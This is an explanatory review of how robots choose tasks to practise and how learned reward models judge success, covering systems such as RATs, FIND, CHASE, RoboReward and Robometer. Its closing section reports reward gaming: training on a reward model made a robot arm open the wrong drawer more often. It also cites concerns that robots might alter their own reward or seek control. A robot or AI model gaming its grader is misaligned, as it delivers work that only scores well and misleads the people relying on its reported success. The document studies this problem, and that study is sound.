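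Goal GAN uses two neural networks. One generates goals, and the other learns to classify whether a goal falls inside the difficulty band. The robot practises the generated goals along with some old ones, and its success rates provide new training data for both networks. The team tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to reach positions on an open floor and in a U-shaped maze. Setting the band's lower limit anywhere below a 25% success rate and its upper limit anywhere above 75% gave much the same result.

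Goal GAN assumes that a robot able to reach some goals will occasionally reach nearby ones. This is reasonable for positions on a floor, which were the only goals the four-legged robot could set, but no series of small changes to the goal leads from opening a drawer to folding a shirt.

Baranes and Oudeyer had worked on the same problem earlier. In their method, SAGG-RIAC, a robot chooses goals at which its competence is improving. This applies the idea of learning progress to skills instead of predictions. Florensa and colleagues found that SAGG-RIAC explored less efficiently than Goal GAN in their experiments.

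### Fifty rounds of play

Goals written in words can cover much more than positions. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, built a system called RATs, in which language models propose tasks for a simulated robot arm and write programs to carry them out. In one of its simulators, the system started with 13 ready-made functions, for example to find an object in a camera image, plan a grasp or close the gripper. Each round of play goes as follows:

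1. **Propose.** A language model sees a description of the scene, the skills in the library with their success rates, and the last ten tasks. It suggests several new tasks, and a formula picks one.
2. **Write.** Other models plan the task and turn the plan into Python code.
3. **Run.** The robot carries out the code in simulation.
4. **Verify.** The system checks the final result and each step.
5. **Diagnose.** If the attempt failed, a model looks for the first step that went wrong and suggests a repair. The robot can make up to five attempts.
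6. **Store.** After a success, the system turns the useful parts of the program into new functions. After a failure, it records a short lesson.

The language models never change, so everything the robot learns is in the library and the list of lessons. A new function starts as experimental. It becomes "verified" after at least three uses if at least half of them succeeded. The system hides a function from later plans if, after ten or more uses, no more than a fifth of them succeeded.

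In the second round of one run, the robot failed to pull open a side-table drawer. In response, the system wrote two functions, one to work out which way a drawer opens and one to choose a grasp for pulling. The robot later used both to pull open a drawer and, in a test, to open a cabinet.

### How the robot picks a task

RATs scores each proposal with

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r).

For a task with one object and one skill, novelty is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the robot has tried that combination. For larger tasks, the system averages this value over the combinations. The number r estimates how reliably the required skills work. The second factor is 1 when r is 0.5 and falls to 0 when success is certain or impossible.

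Suppose the robot is choosing between two tasks. It has never tried the first, so novelty is 1, and r is 0.9. The score is 1 × 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. It has tried the second three times, so novelty is 1/√4 = 0.5, and r is 0.5. The score is 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The robot picks the second task because it has more left to learn there, even though the task is less new.

These are the scores from an actual round, the fifteenth of a run:

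| Proposed task | Novelty | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the top drawer shut | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull a partly open drawer out further | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift a tissue box | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put a black cloth in the drawer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The lifting function had worked in 5 of 12 uses, or 42%. The system used a cautious lower estimate of 19%, so one lucky success wouldn't make a new skill look reliable. The robot then failed four times to lift the tissue box, which led the system to propose a function for centring its grasp.

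The same round shows how easily practice can become repetitive. All four tasks got full marks for novelty, so novelty didn't affect the choice. The robot had pushed drawers shut twice in the previous ten rounds, but this drawer still counted as new. In six of those ten rounds, the task was to lift something straight up, such as a sandal, a toothpaste tube or a videocassette.

The value of 0.9 for pulling the drawer also looks too high. The calculation included simple abilities such as opening the gripper, and in later tests on other furniture, the robot opened something in only 20% of attempts.

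### How much did play help?

Zhang and colleagues tested RATs on 60 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop problems, which the robot had not practised. It succeeded in 43.8% of attempts. CaP-Agent0, an existing agent that writes robot programs using only ready-made functions, succeeded in 23.2%. But RATs also plans, checks and retries more thoroughly than CaP-Agent0, so the team tested the two improvements separately:

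| Skills in the library | CaP-Agent0 | RATs' own procedure |
|---|---|---|
| None from play | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| From play on random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| From play on tasks chosen by score | 32.3% | 44.3% |

The last figure differs slightly from 43.8% because this comparison used half as many attempts. Most of the headline improvement came from the better execution procedure, which added 12 or 13 percentage points, while play on chosen tasks added 8 or 9. In a second simulator, MolmoSpaces, success rose from 21% to 38%, and play contributed about 5 points of that gain.

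Random play also lasted 50 rounds but added only 1.5 to 2 points, probably because tasks that are far too hard produce no working code to store and tasks that are too easy produce nothing new. The evidence that choosing tasks matters is fairly strong with CaP-Agent0, where the two kinds of play differ by 7.6 points over 600 attempts each. With RATs' own procedure, the difference is 6 points over 300 attempts each. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven if the attempts were independent.

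The benefits were also uneven. With CaP-Agent0, nearly three quarters of the gain from play came from one third of the tasks, those that tested handling of different objects. On one set of spatial tasks, random play did better than chosen play, 32% to 23%. In MolmoSpaces, adding the learned skills to CaP-Agent0 lowered its success rate at picking things up from 23% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stored skill can do harm when it doesn't fit the new task.

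Play was a better use of computation than retries. The 50 rounds took about 30 million tokens. When the team gave CaP-Agent0 a similar amount of extra computation for retries during the tests, its success rate rose only to 26%, compared with 32.3% when it used the skills from play. In a sample of ten rounds, proposing tasks used 1.9% of the tokens and diagnosing failures used 40.5%.

### Using the skills on a real arm

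Zhang and colleagues then gave the skills from simulated play to a program-writing agent that controlled a real robot. The agent's tasks were to pick up a cube or put one in a bowl. It succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts with the skills and 24 of 80 without them. If the skills made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in four, so this test doesn't show that the skills helped.

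A second test provides better evidence. With skills learned from play in MolmoSpaces, the agent succeeded in 15 of 60 attempts to swap two cubes or close a drawer, compared with 2 of 60 without them. A gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. The robot still failed three times out of four, and none of its play took place in the real world.

### Storing skills without choosing tasks

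A robot can build a growing library of skills without setting its own tasks. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, people supply the list of tasks and the system chooses only their order. A language-model agent writes a program for each task, studies detailed records of what went wrong, and stores any repair that a second agent can reproduce. In one task, a robot had to pick up a radio from a table, but its planner rejected every approach because the target position was too close to the table's edge. The agent wrote a routine that tried approaching from other sides, and the system stored this as general advice for similar failures.

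With the language model Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE succeeded in 99% of attempts across 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks, far more than RATs. But this doesn't show that assigned tasks are better practice than self-set ones. ASPIRE had practised its test tasks in other layouts, while RATs first saw its test tasks during the test. RATs also used an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model matters a great deal, because on one set of ten tasks ASPIRE reached 99% with Opus 5.5 even when it started with an empty library.

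Stored skills mattered more for unfamiliar tasks. After practising 90 tasks with the older Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE succeeded in 31% of attempts at longer tasks it had never tried, compared with 4% for CaP-Agent0. Its success rate rose as its library of skills grew.

If people can list the tasks in advance, it makes sense for the robot to practise those. Self-set tasks are most useful when nobody can list the tasks, for instance when a robot is about to enter a house with unfamiliar cupboards. RATs tests only part of that situation, because the robot played in simulators whose objects and movements resembled those in the tests.

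### Self-set tasks in a video game

*SIMA 2* is an agent from Google DeepMind that plays video games using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing. The team then put it in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never played, where it trained only on its own attempts. Google's Gemini model set tasks that seemed achievable from the current situation. A separate Gemini model watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores would agree with people's preferences on a small set of recordings.

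The team first tested the scoring and learning apart from task-setting, using a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At the start, the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced players. But the team used the same kind of Gemini score both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so some of the gain may reflect what Gemini tends to score highly.

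The test of self-set tasks used a more independent measure. After the agent had practised tasks set by Gemini, people told it to work through the game's sequence of technologies. It got much further than it had before practising and built a shelter within an hour. However, the researchers had told Gemini to focus on gathering, crafting, menus and building, which a player needs to progress. They also gave Gemini the agent's results so that it could set more tasks where the agent was weak. For example, the agent had struggled with the crafting menu but learned to use it through extra practice.

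DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* presents these skills as building blocks for robots. It also lists precise keyboard and mouse control as an open problem, and a robot's hands are much harder to control than a game character.

### A real arm that practises what it does badly

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, let a real robot arm choose what to practise. Its table held two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The system, FIND, has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer. It uses a vision-language model to check the table and identify which tasks are currently possible. It then picks one of those at random, weighting each by 1 minus the robot's success rate in its last 20 attempts.

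For example, the arm might currently open the drawer 90% of the time, stack the cubes 50% of the time and hang up the mug 30% of the time. The weights are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. If these are the only possible tasks, FIND picks the drawer 8% of the time, the cubes 38% and the mug 54%.

RATs gives a low score to a task that looks impossible, whereas FIND gives the highest weight to a task that always fails. FIND's weighting works because the researchers chose tasks that the arm could already do some of the time. If someone added an impossible task to the list, the arm would practise it more than any other.

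The arm started with a vision-language-action model trained on 50 demonstrations of each task. FIND left this model unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a smaller policy that corrects its movements. The reward was 1 if a vision-language model judged from before-and-after pictures that the task was complete. People assessed the results separately and found that the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, averaged over five runs. The improvement was much smaller when the system did not favour tasks the robot was weak at.

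### Learning a skill in order to find something

A robot can also choose what to learn in the middle of a job that someone has given it. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, a person might ask for a mug that is nowhere in sight. The robot lists the places where the mug could be, then chooses what to investigate and whether to learn a new skill first. It scores each option as

information + η × skill value − λ × cost,

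where η and λ are weights. Information is the share of the robot's uncertainty that the investigation should remove. If the mug is equally likely to be in any of four places, looking in one of them removes about 41% of the uncertainty on average. Skill value estimates how many of the robot's other blocked investigations the new skill would make possible.

Suppose one of the four places is an open shelf and the other three are closed cupboards, which the robot can't yet open. The cost is 0.1 for looking on the shelf and 0.6 for learning to open cupboards, and λ is 0.5. Without the skill term, the shelf scores 0.36 and a cupboard scores 0.11, so the robot tries the shelf first. If η is 0.5 and the skill value is 1, the cupboard's score rises to 0.61, and the robot starts by learning to open cupboards. It might then spend half an hour learning when the mug is on the shelf, but it will be better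 prepared for the next request.

When a robot lacks a skill, a general-purpose model attempts the task a limited number of times, and a smaller policy trains on the parts that worked. The policy is added to the skill library only if it passes tests in new arrangements. Learning to open drawers and cabinets took at most 30 minutes, and the finished skill worked at least 75% of the time in later tests.

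In simulated tasks where the robot lacked both the object's location and a necessary skill, CHASE succeeded 50–80% of the time, depending on the scene. Methods with a fixed set of skills succeeded 0–10% of the time, as expected, because the researchers had removed a skill they needed. A version that could learn skills but ignored skill value provides a more informative comparison. It succeeded 45–70% of the time, so most of the benefit came from being able to learn at all. Wang and colleagues also tested how well the system searched and inspected on a real robot, but those tests don't establish that it learned new skills there.

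### What is worth practising?

Many of the tasks that RATs' score favours may have little use. For example, a robot can always find another object to lift, such as a sandal or a videocassette. *OMNI* tries to filter out similar tasks that are learnable but pointless.

RATs and SIMA 2, like OMNI-EPIC, rely on a language model to judge which tasks are sensible. The researchers steered it further by instructing RATs' proposer to explore and SIMA 2's to get ahead in a game.

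It is hard to predict which practice will be useful. After 50 rounds in MolmoSpaces, the RATs library contained 27 learned functions. The robot used only 14 of them in 400 test attempts, and more than half of its calls were to functions that locate objects in camera images. Practicing lifting a sandal can help even though the chore itself may be pointless, because many other chores also involve finding an object and grasping it from above.

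FIND and CHASE largely avoid this problem because FIND takes its tasks from a list that people wrote, and CHASE learns skills that someone's request requires. Both give the robot less freedom to choose, but people have more reason to expect the practice to be useful.

### Movements that nobody programmed

RATs and ASPIRE can write new programs, but those programs can only combine the movement and sensing functions that people have provided. If no function controls how hard the gripper squeezes, the robot can't learn to handle an egg gently, even if it proposes many tasks involving eggs. Both papers list this as a limitation.

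*InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. The robot starts with a vision-language-action model that can carry out short movements by name, such as "lift upward". When someone assigns a new task, a vision-language model plans it and identifies any movements the robot doesn't know. Pouring from a bottle, for example, requires tilting the bottle and then bringing it upright. For each missing movement, the vision-language model proposes which way and how far to move, and the robot tries it. Successful attempts become training data, from which the robot's own policy learns the new movements.

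A real robot arm learned to twist open a bottle with 92% success and to pour with 96%, without a demonstration of either. An agent that wrote programs without this practice succeeded 32% and 16% of the time. The arm then combined both skills in a sequence of 14 movements and succeeded 80% of the time. Each new movement could only be a shift along or a rotation about a single axis, at a fixed speed, which excludes many useful movements, such as wiping a curved bowl.

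### Practising with nobody in the room

A simulator can reset every object after each attempt, but a real table stays as the robot left it. Fang and colleagues point out that a robot able to reset the objects after any failure might already have most of the abilities it was supposed to learn. FIND therefore starts each attempt from the state in which the last one ended.

In a six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts and people had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases an object had fallen into an awkward position, in 7 the robot couldn't separate objects, and in 2 something was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The method also needs tasks that set up one another, as opening and closing a drawer do. Cracking an egg wouldn't work because the robot can't reverse it.

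Engineers can also automate the resets. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* gives a team of coding agents an interface that resets the scene and checks the results, so the agents can improve a real robot's policies for tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties. The resulting policies score 99% on a measure that normally counts a set of eight tries as a success if any one of them succeeds. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded 44% of the time would also score 99%.

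Robots described as "autonomous" can still depend on human work. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that corrects its own failures on assigned tasks, but people give the initial demonstrations and reset the scenes. ASPIRE learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with two real arms, and over three sessions cut its average time per completed turn from about 17 minutes to 3. A person scrambled the cube, gave the agent some initial guidance and reset the scene between sessions. Lu and colleagues say that unattended learning will also require safety monitoring and a way to keep the robot calibrated.

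Long practice wears out both the robot and the things it handles. At FIND's pace of 76 attempts an hour, a robot that practised for eight hours every night would make more than 200,000 attempts a year. If one in eight opened the same kitchen drawer, that drawer would open about 76 times a night. RATs' score and FIND's weights don't account for this wear. CHASE subtracts a penalty for sensing, execution, failed attempts and learning, so a designer could add wear and breakage to it.

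Preferring tasks of medium difficulty is also risky because a robot that seeks out tasks with a 50% chance of success will fail about half the time. These failures do no harm in a simulator or with a wooden cube, but they could break wine glasses. RATs screens its programs for unsafe code before running them, but a valid program can still make the robot drop a glass. For now, the simplest protection is for people to decide what the robot can reach, as Fang and colleagues did when they set up the robot's table.

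## How can a robot tell whether it has succeeded?

A robot that invents its own tasks also needs a test for each one. If it decides to hang a mug on a hook, and the test counts a mug that only leans against the hook as hung, the robot will practise leaning mugs, and more practice won't correct the mistake. Such errors can spread, because RATs would store the faulty program for later use and FIND would reward the faulty attempt.

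Having a person judge every attempt is slow, and in a real kitchen a program can't read variables such as object positions directly, as it can in a simulator. The main alternative is a reward model that scores attempts from camera images. On some simple tasks, the best of these models now train a real robot arm almost as well as human judgments do. However, most make larger errors on failed attempts than on successful ones, which matters because a robot learning something new fails most of the time.

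### From camera images to a score

A reward model receives frames from the robot's camera and a sentence such as "pull the drawer out". Most recent ones are vision-language models with some extra training. The model may output a success label of 1 or 0, a progress score such as 0.6, or a judgment of which of two videos shows the better attempt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a picture or a demonstration can replace the sentence. Either can show physical details that words leave out, but someone usually has to provide it.

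During one attempt at the drawer, the progress score might be 0.1 as the arm approaches, 0.4 when it grips the handle, 0.7 when the drawer is half open and 1 at the end. A success label would stay at 0 until the last moment, so it is another sparse reward.

Progress scores also seem to be easier to learn. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict either progress scores or success labels on three simulated tasks, then used them to train policies. The learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, while the learned success labels worked much worse. A scale from 1 to 5 worked as well as a continuous one. Reward models with smaller errors tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

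### Turning progress into reward

If the robot received its progress score as a reward at every step, it might collect the most reward by stopping with the drawer half open, like the arm that hovered beside the handle.

Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in progress:

r = γp′ − p,

where p is the progress before a step and p′ is the progress after it. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, going from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.295. If the hand then slips and progress falls to 0.4, the robot loses 0.104. Waiting at 0.5 costs 0.005 per step.

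As with any potential-based shaping, the best policy stays the same. When the rewards over T steps are discounted and added up, the γp′ from each step cancels the −p from the next, which leaves

γᵀp_T − p₀.

The designer treats the final progress p_T as 0, whatever the robot has achieved, so only −p₀ remains. Because the starting progress p₀ doesn't depend on the policy, the shaping lowers every policy's total by the same amount, and the separate reward for success still determines which policy is best.

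This protects the robot from errors in the progress score. A model that gives 0.9 to a hand waiting beside a closed drawer may slow down learning, but it can't make waiting the best policy. The guarantee doesn't cover the reward for success. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) proposes adding a bonus when the estimated progress passes a threshold. If a nearly open drawer also passes the threshold, nearly opening it may become the best policy, and training tends to produce policies that exploit such errors.

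### Learning about failure from successful recordings

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a model trained only on them learns little about failure. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure for RoboReward by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot shows a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short, so the robot appeared to stop halfway.

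The team combined these examples with real attempts that people had scored, for a total of 45,072 training examples scored from 1 to 5. It then tested 22 models on 2,831 examples whose labels people had checked. The larger RoboReward model was wrong by an average of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. Training the smaller RoboReward model without the artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

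Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, made use of failures that nobody had scored. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, but easy to say that a successful attempt at the same task is better. Their model learned from more than a million recordings, covering 21 types of robot as well as people, and from three kinds of comparison:

- a success and a failure at the same task
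- videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
- a normal video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards

Each video in a pair had eight frames, so the model couldn't use length as a clue. When it ranked attempts by progress, its rankings were on average 14% closer to the correct order than those of earlier models. Across several uses, including reinforcement learning and choosing which recordings to imitate, robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often with it as with the best alternative.

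*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) needs no training on robot rewards. It gives an ordinary vision-language model the video so far, along with a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". If this probability rises from 1% to 50%, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7.

Chen and colleagues argue that open models are better at understanding videos than at writing numbers. When the open model Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a percentage for each frame, the correlation with the frames' real order was 0.32. With TOPReward, the same model reached 0.94, compared with 0.86 for Robometer. This test used only successful attempts, so any score that rose steadily with time would have been perfect. The team therefore also tested 150 successes and 129 failures. With a larger version of Qwen3-VL, TOPReward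 scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for judging progress, judging completion and comparing two frames, using recordings from 24 sources. Training raised the share of progress scores within 0.2 of their label from 42% to 51%, but accuracy on completion stayed at 69%. Speed also mattered, since a progress score took about 0.4 seconds and a comparison about 7. During reinforcement learning, the team computed a new score only every ten steps and reused it in between.

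### What happens to robots trained this way

Lee and colleagues gave a real arm 6,000 steps of practice on each of two tasks, with a reward at the end of every attempt. They then tested each policy 20 times:

| Source of reward | Opening a drawer | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10% | 5% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% | 10% |
| RoboReward | 80% | 50% |
| A person | 90% | 75% |

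Researchers can also use a reward model to select which past attempts a robot should imitate. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four real tasks, then trained policies mainly on the attempts with high progress scores. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 47% to 62% at opening a drawer. When the same vision-language model scored the attempts without its extra training, success fell to 18% at opening a drawer and from 43% to 32% at stacking a can on a cube. Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to give more weight to the useful parts of 50 demonstrations for each of six real tasks. The total score, including partial credit, was 40.7 out of 60, compared with 28.7 for ordinary imitation.

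Later comparisons under matched conditions were less encouraging. Wu and colleagues tried to improve a simulated policy that already succeeded 55.6% of the time. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks. Liu and colleagues measured how well reward models agreed with human-checked labels on 90 tasks, without training policies; 60% of the attempts had failed.

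| Reward model | Success after improving a trained policy | Success after training from scratch | Agreement with checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 53.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Robometer | 57.4% | 4.4% | 63.5% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% | 4.5% | not tested |
| Large Reward Models (progress) | 58.9% | 6.5% | not tested |

RoboReward and TOPReward made the trained policy slightly worse. The first column gives only a limited comparison, because even the simulator's own reward reached only 60.7% and the team trained just one policy with each reward model. When policies were trained from scratch, none of these models beat a plain reward of 1 for success, which reached 8.8%. The models had learned mostly from fairly competent behaviour, which may explain why they gave so little guidance to a policy still moving at random.

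RoboStep gives the vision-language model an easier job. GPT-5.5 first divides a task into steps, such as reaching the handle, gripping it and pulling, and writes reward code for each one. A smaller model then uses camera images to judge only whether the current step is complete. Policies trained this way succeeded 49.0% of the time. This is much better, but the reward code could read exact positions from the simulator, so the method relied less on camera images. When simulator rules also determined whether a step was complete, success rose to 58.8%. Images worked better than those rules for fluids and for objects that change shape, such as cloth, because a few positions don't fully describe the result.

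### When most reported successes are false

Suppose a reward model correctly passes 95% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures. If the robot's true success rate is s, the share of reported successes that are real is

0.95s / (0.95s + 0.05(1 − s)).

For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| Robot's success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
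| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. But at a success rate of 1%, a robot that imitated the successes it reports would mostly imitate failures. For 90% of reported successes to be real at that rate, the model could wrongly pass only about one failure in 940.

This is a serious problem for self-set tasks because a robot is usually bad at a task it has just invented. Demonstrations help by raising the initial success rate. The arm in FIND started at 55%, and at that rate 96% of the successes reported by such a model would be real. A second check also helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Requiring both to pass would raise the share of reported successes that are real in the bottom row from 16% to 78%. Asking the same model two questions about the same picture probably won't produce independent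 errors, but using a second camera or a touch sensor might come closer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of error in RoboStep by adding them artificially. With perfect checks, policies succeeded 94.0% of the time. Success fell to 66.0% when the checks wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when they wrongly passed 30% of unfinished steps. A robot can try again after a wrong rejection, but a wrong pass gives it a bonus and starts rewarding the next step before the current one is finished.

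The more often a robot checks its progress, the more likely it is to mistake an unfinished subtask for a finished one. If each check had an independent 5% chance of this error, the chance of at least one error in 20 checks would be 64%. In one group of RoboStep's tasks, policies succeeded 12.7% of the time with a check every 16 steps and 31.4% with a check every 128.

### Confusing progress with elapsed time

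Robometer and Large Reward Models learn to estimate progress partly from how much of a demonstration has elapsed. In a successful demonstration with ten frames, the third frame gets a label of 0.3 and the tenth gets 1. Nobody has to label each frame by hand, but real progress isn't steady. A robot may spend half its time lining up a key and then open the lock in a second. Worse, the model may learn that progress rises whenever time passes or the arm moves.

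Liu and colleagues found signs of this in their benchmark. Robometer compared pairs of frames from the same attempt to determine which showed more progress, or whether they were about equal. It was correct in 80.1% of cases when the attempt was successful and 63.2% when it was unsuccessful. In one video, a robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside the box where it belonged. Progress should have fallen from 70% to 0%, but Robometer's score was 71% after the drop.

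Their own model, Yuheng, compares each new frame with a few pictures from one successful demonstration, each labelled with a progress value. Suppose a picture of the hand on the handle is labelled 0.25 and one of a half-open drawer is labelled 0.7. If Yuheng gives these pictures weights of 0.3 and 0.7, its progress estimate is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.565. Yuheng's score for the dropped fork fell from 68% to 3%.

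Yuheng learned from only 16,321 attempts, including failures. Other AI models had labelled these attempts by what happened in them rather than by how much time had passed. Yuheng's larger version scored 75.7% on the benchmark, slightly above the 75.5% GPT-6 Astra scored with the same reference pictures. A version trained on elapsed time scored 58.5%, so better labels mattered more than a huge dataset.

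A robot that has just invented a task has no successful demonstration to supply the reference pictures, but a short video of a person doing the task may be enough. Using four pictures of a human hand putting a cucumber into a crate, Yuheng scored a successful attempt by a robot gripper at 97.6% and one by a robotic hand at 90.1%. When the robotic hand dropped the cucumber outside the crate, the final score was 1.1%.

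### Mistakes and recoveries

A video played backwards is a poor substitute for a recording of a real mistake because it can show physically impossible events, such as a dropped bottle rising into the gripper. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 3,156 real recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers. Labels mark the stages of each task and the frames that contain errors.

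The team also built a progress model with a memory of earlier images. If the current image could show a task that is either 20% or 80% complete, averaging gives 50%, which is wrong in both cases. The model instead keeps both possibilities and chooses the one closer to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where about a fifth of the test recordings contained mistakes, this gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when taking the median of the possibilities. An earlier method, SARM, had an error of 3.5 points with the same training labels, so the improvement over existing methods was small. Both models need new stage labels for every task.

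Noticing a setback is especially useful if the robot can act on it. Zhang and colleagues disturbed RoboStep's simulated tasks partway through, undoing some of the robot's work. The robot finished 76.0% of the tasks when the vision-language model could send the policy back to an earlier step, compared with 1.5% when it couldn't.

### New robots, long tasks and hidden results

A reward model with a low average error can still make large errors on a particular robot. RoboReward's error averaged 0.67 points overall but 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across groups of recordings with different robots, scenes and camera angles. Before relying on a reward model in a new kitchen, someone would need to check it against labelled attempts by the robot used there, recorded with that robot's cameras.

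Long tasks are difficult because a few recent frames may not show what has already happened. Picking up the first of four plates can look just like picking up the third, especially if a cupboard door hides the plates already inside. Zhang and colleagues' survey recommends that reward models record which parts of a task are finished, which remain and which have been undone. RoboStep's step counter is a simple version of this.

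Images can't show some results, such as whether a drawer has latched. The survey recommends adding force and touch sensors, which can also detect a loose grip before the object falls. A robot could tug the drawer to test the latch, but someone or something would first have to recognise that the task needed this test. The survey also recommends testing whether models can flag cases where the images don't contain the answer, since a confident guess could be unsafe.

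### How an imperfect reward model can still help

Choosing the best of several options is easier than measuring success exactly. If a reward model overestimates every option by 0.2, the best one still ranks first.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, used a learned progress estimate in this way. They first trained three models on videos of people:

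- a policy that predicts how the wrist and hand will move
- a dynamics model that predicts how a movement will change the scene
- a value model that estimates how close the scene is to success

The robot then practised, and the team used its successes and failures to adapt the dynamics and value models. When a failed attempt seemed recoverable, the system proposed several corrective movements, predicted the result of each, and added the one with the highest value to the training data. The updated policy made new attempts, and the cycle repeated.

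Across seven real tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer and closing it, the average success rate rose from 40% to 81% without people correcting the robot as it practised. On five of the tasks, the method reached 85.3%, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative. It also raised the success rate of a policy already trained on large amounts of robot data from 62.7% to 88.0%. A later version of the paper, *Learning from Failure* (2026), reports that the corrections helped more than other training examples produced from the same models and attempts.

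The value model learned about progress from people's hands, and its estimates were useful without being exact. But the method corrects attempts that the system already knows have failed, so ranking corrections can't replace a test of success. A robot still needs such a test for every task it invents.

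## Could a robot's own rewards lead it away from what people want?

They can. In one experiment, training with a reward model made a real robot arm open the wrong drawer nearly three times as often, even though its success rate rose. People also worry that a robot might change its own reward, that an objective such as empowerment might lead it to seek control, and that practice on many different tasks might teach it to aim at whatever its grader rewards. The evidence for these other concerns comes from theory and language models, not from robots.

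Daniel Dewey argued in 2014 that designing rewards that produce the behaviour people want becomes both more important and harder as learning agents become more general and autonomous. He called this the "reward engineering principle".

### Opening the wrong drawer

For *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues gave a simulated arm the task of opening the middle drawer of a set whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained its policy further with scores from Robometer, the reward model that learned by comparing attempts. For comparison, they also trained policies on the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer.

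| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The team then ran the policies on a real arm. Robometer's policies succeeded in 17.5% of attempts, up from 10.8% for the starting policy, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. RoboReward had a similar effect in simulation.

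A developer who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer also looked accurate overall, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it did so only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that had achieved very little, which are easy to recognise.

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues used a standard formula for training that raises reward while keeping the policy close to its starting behaviour:

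p′(c) = p(c) × E[e^(r/β) | c] / E[e^(r/β)].

Here p(c) is the share of attempts with outcome c before training, p′(c) is the share afterwards, and r is the reward. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting behavior. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The overall average was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt earned exactly the average for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%.

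Training therefore makes the robot open the wrong drawer more often as long as doing so scores above the average attempt, even if opening the right drawer scores higher. If opening the wrong drawer also earns the very highest scores, strong training can make the robot succeed less often, as happened in a simpler version of the experiment.

Researchers can use the same reasoning to predict trouble before training. In another task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. The team predicted which of three arrangements would cause problems. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check requires a person or simulator to label 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy. The team made predictions for nine studies, seven of them before training, and all nine held.

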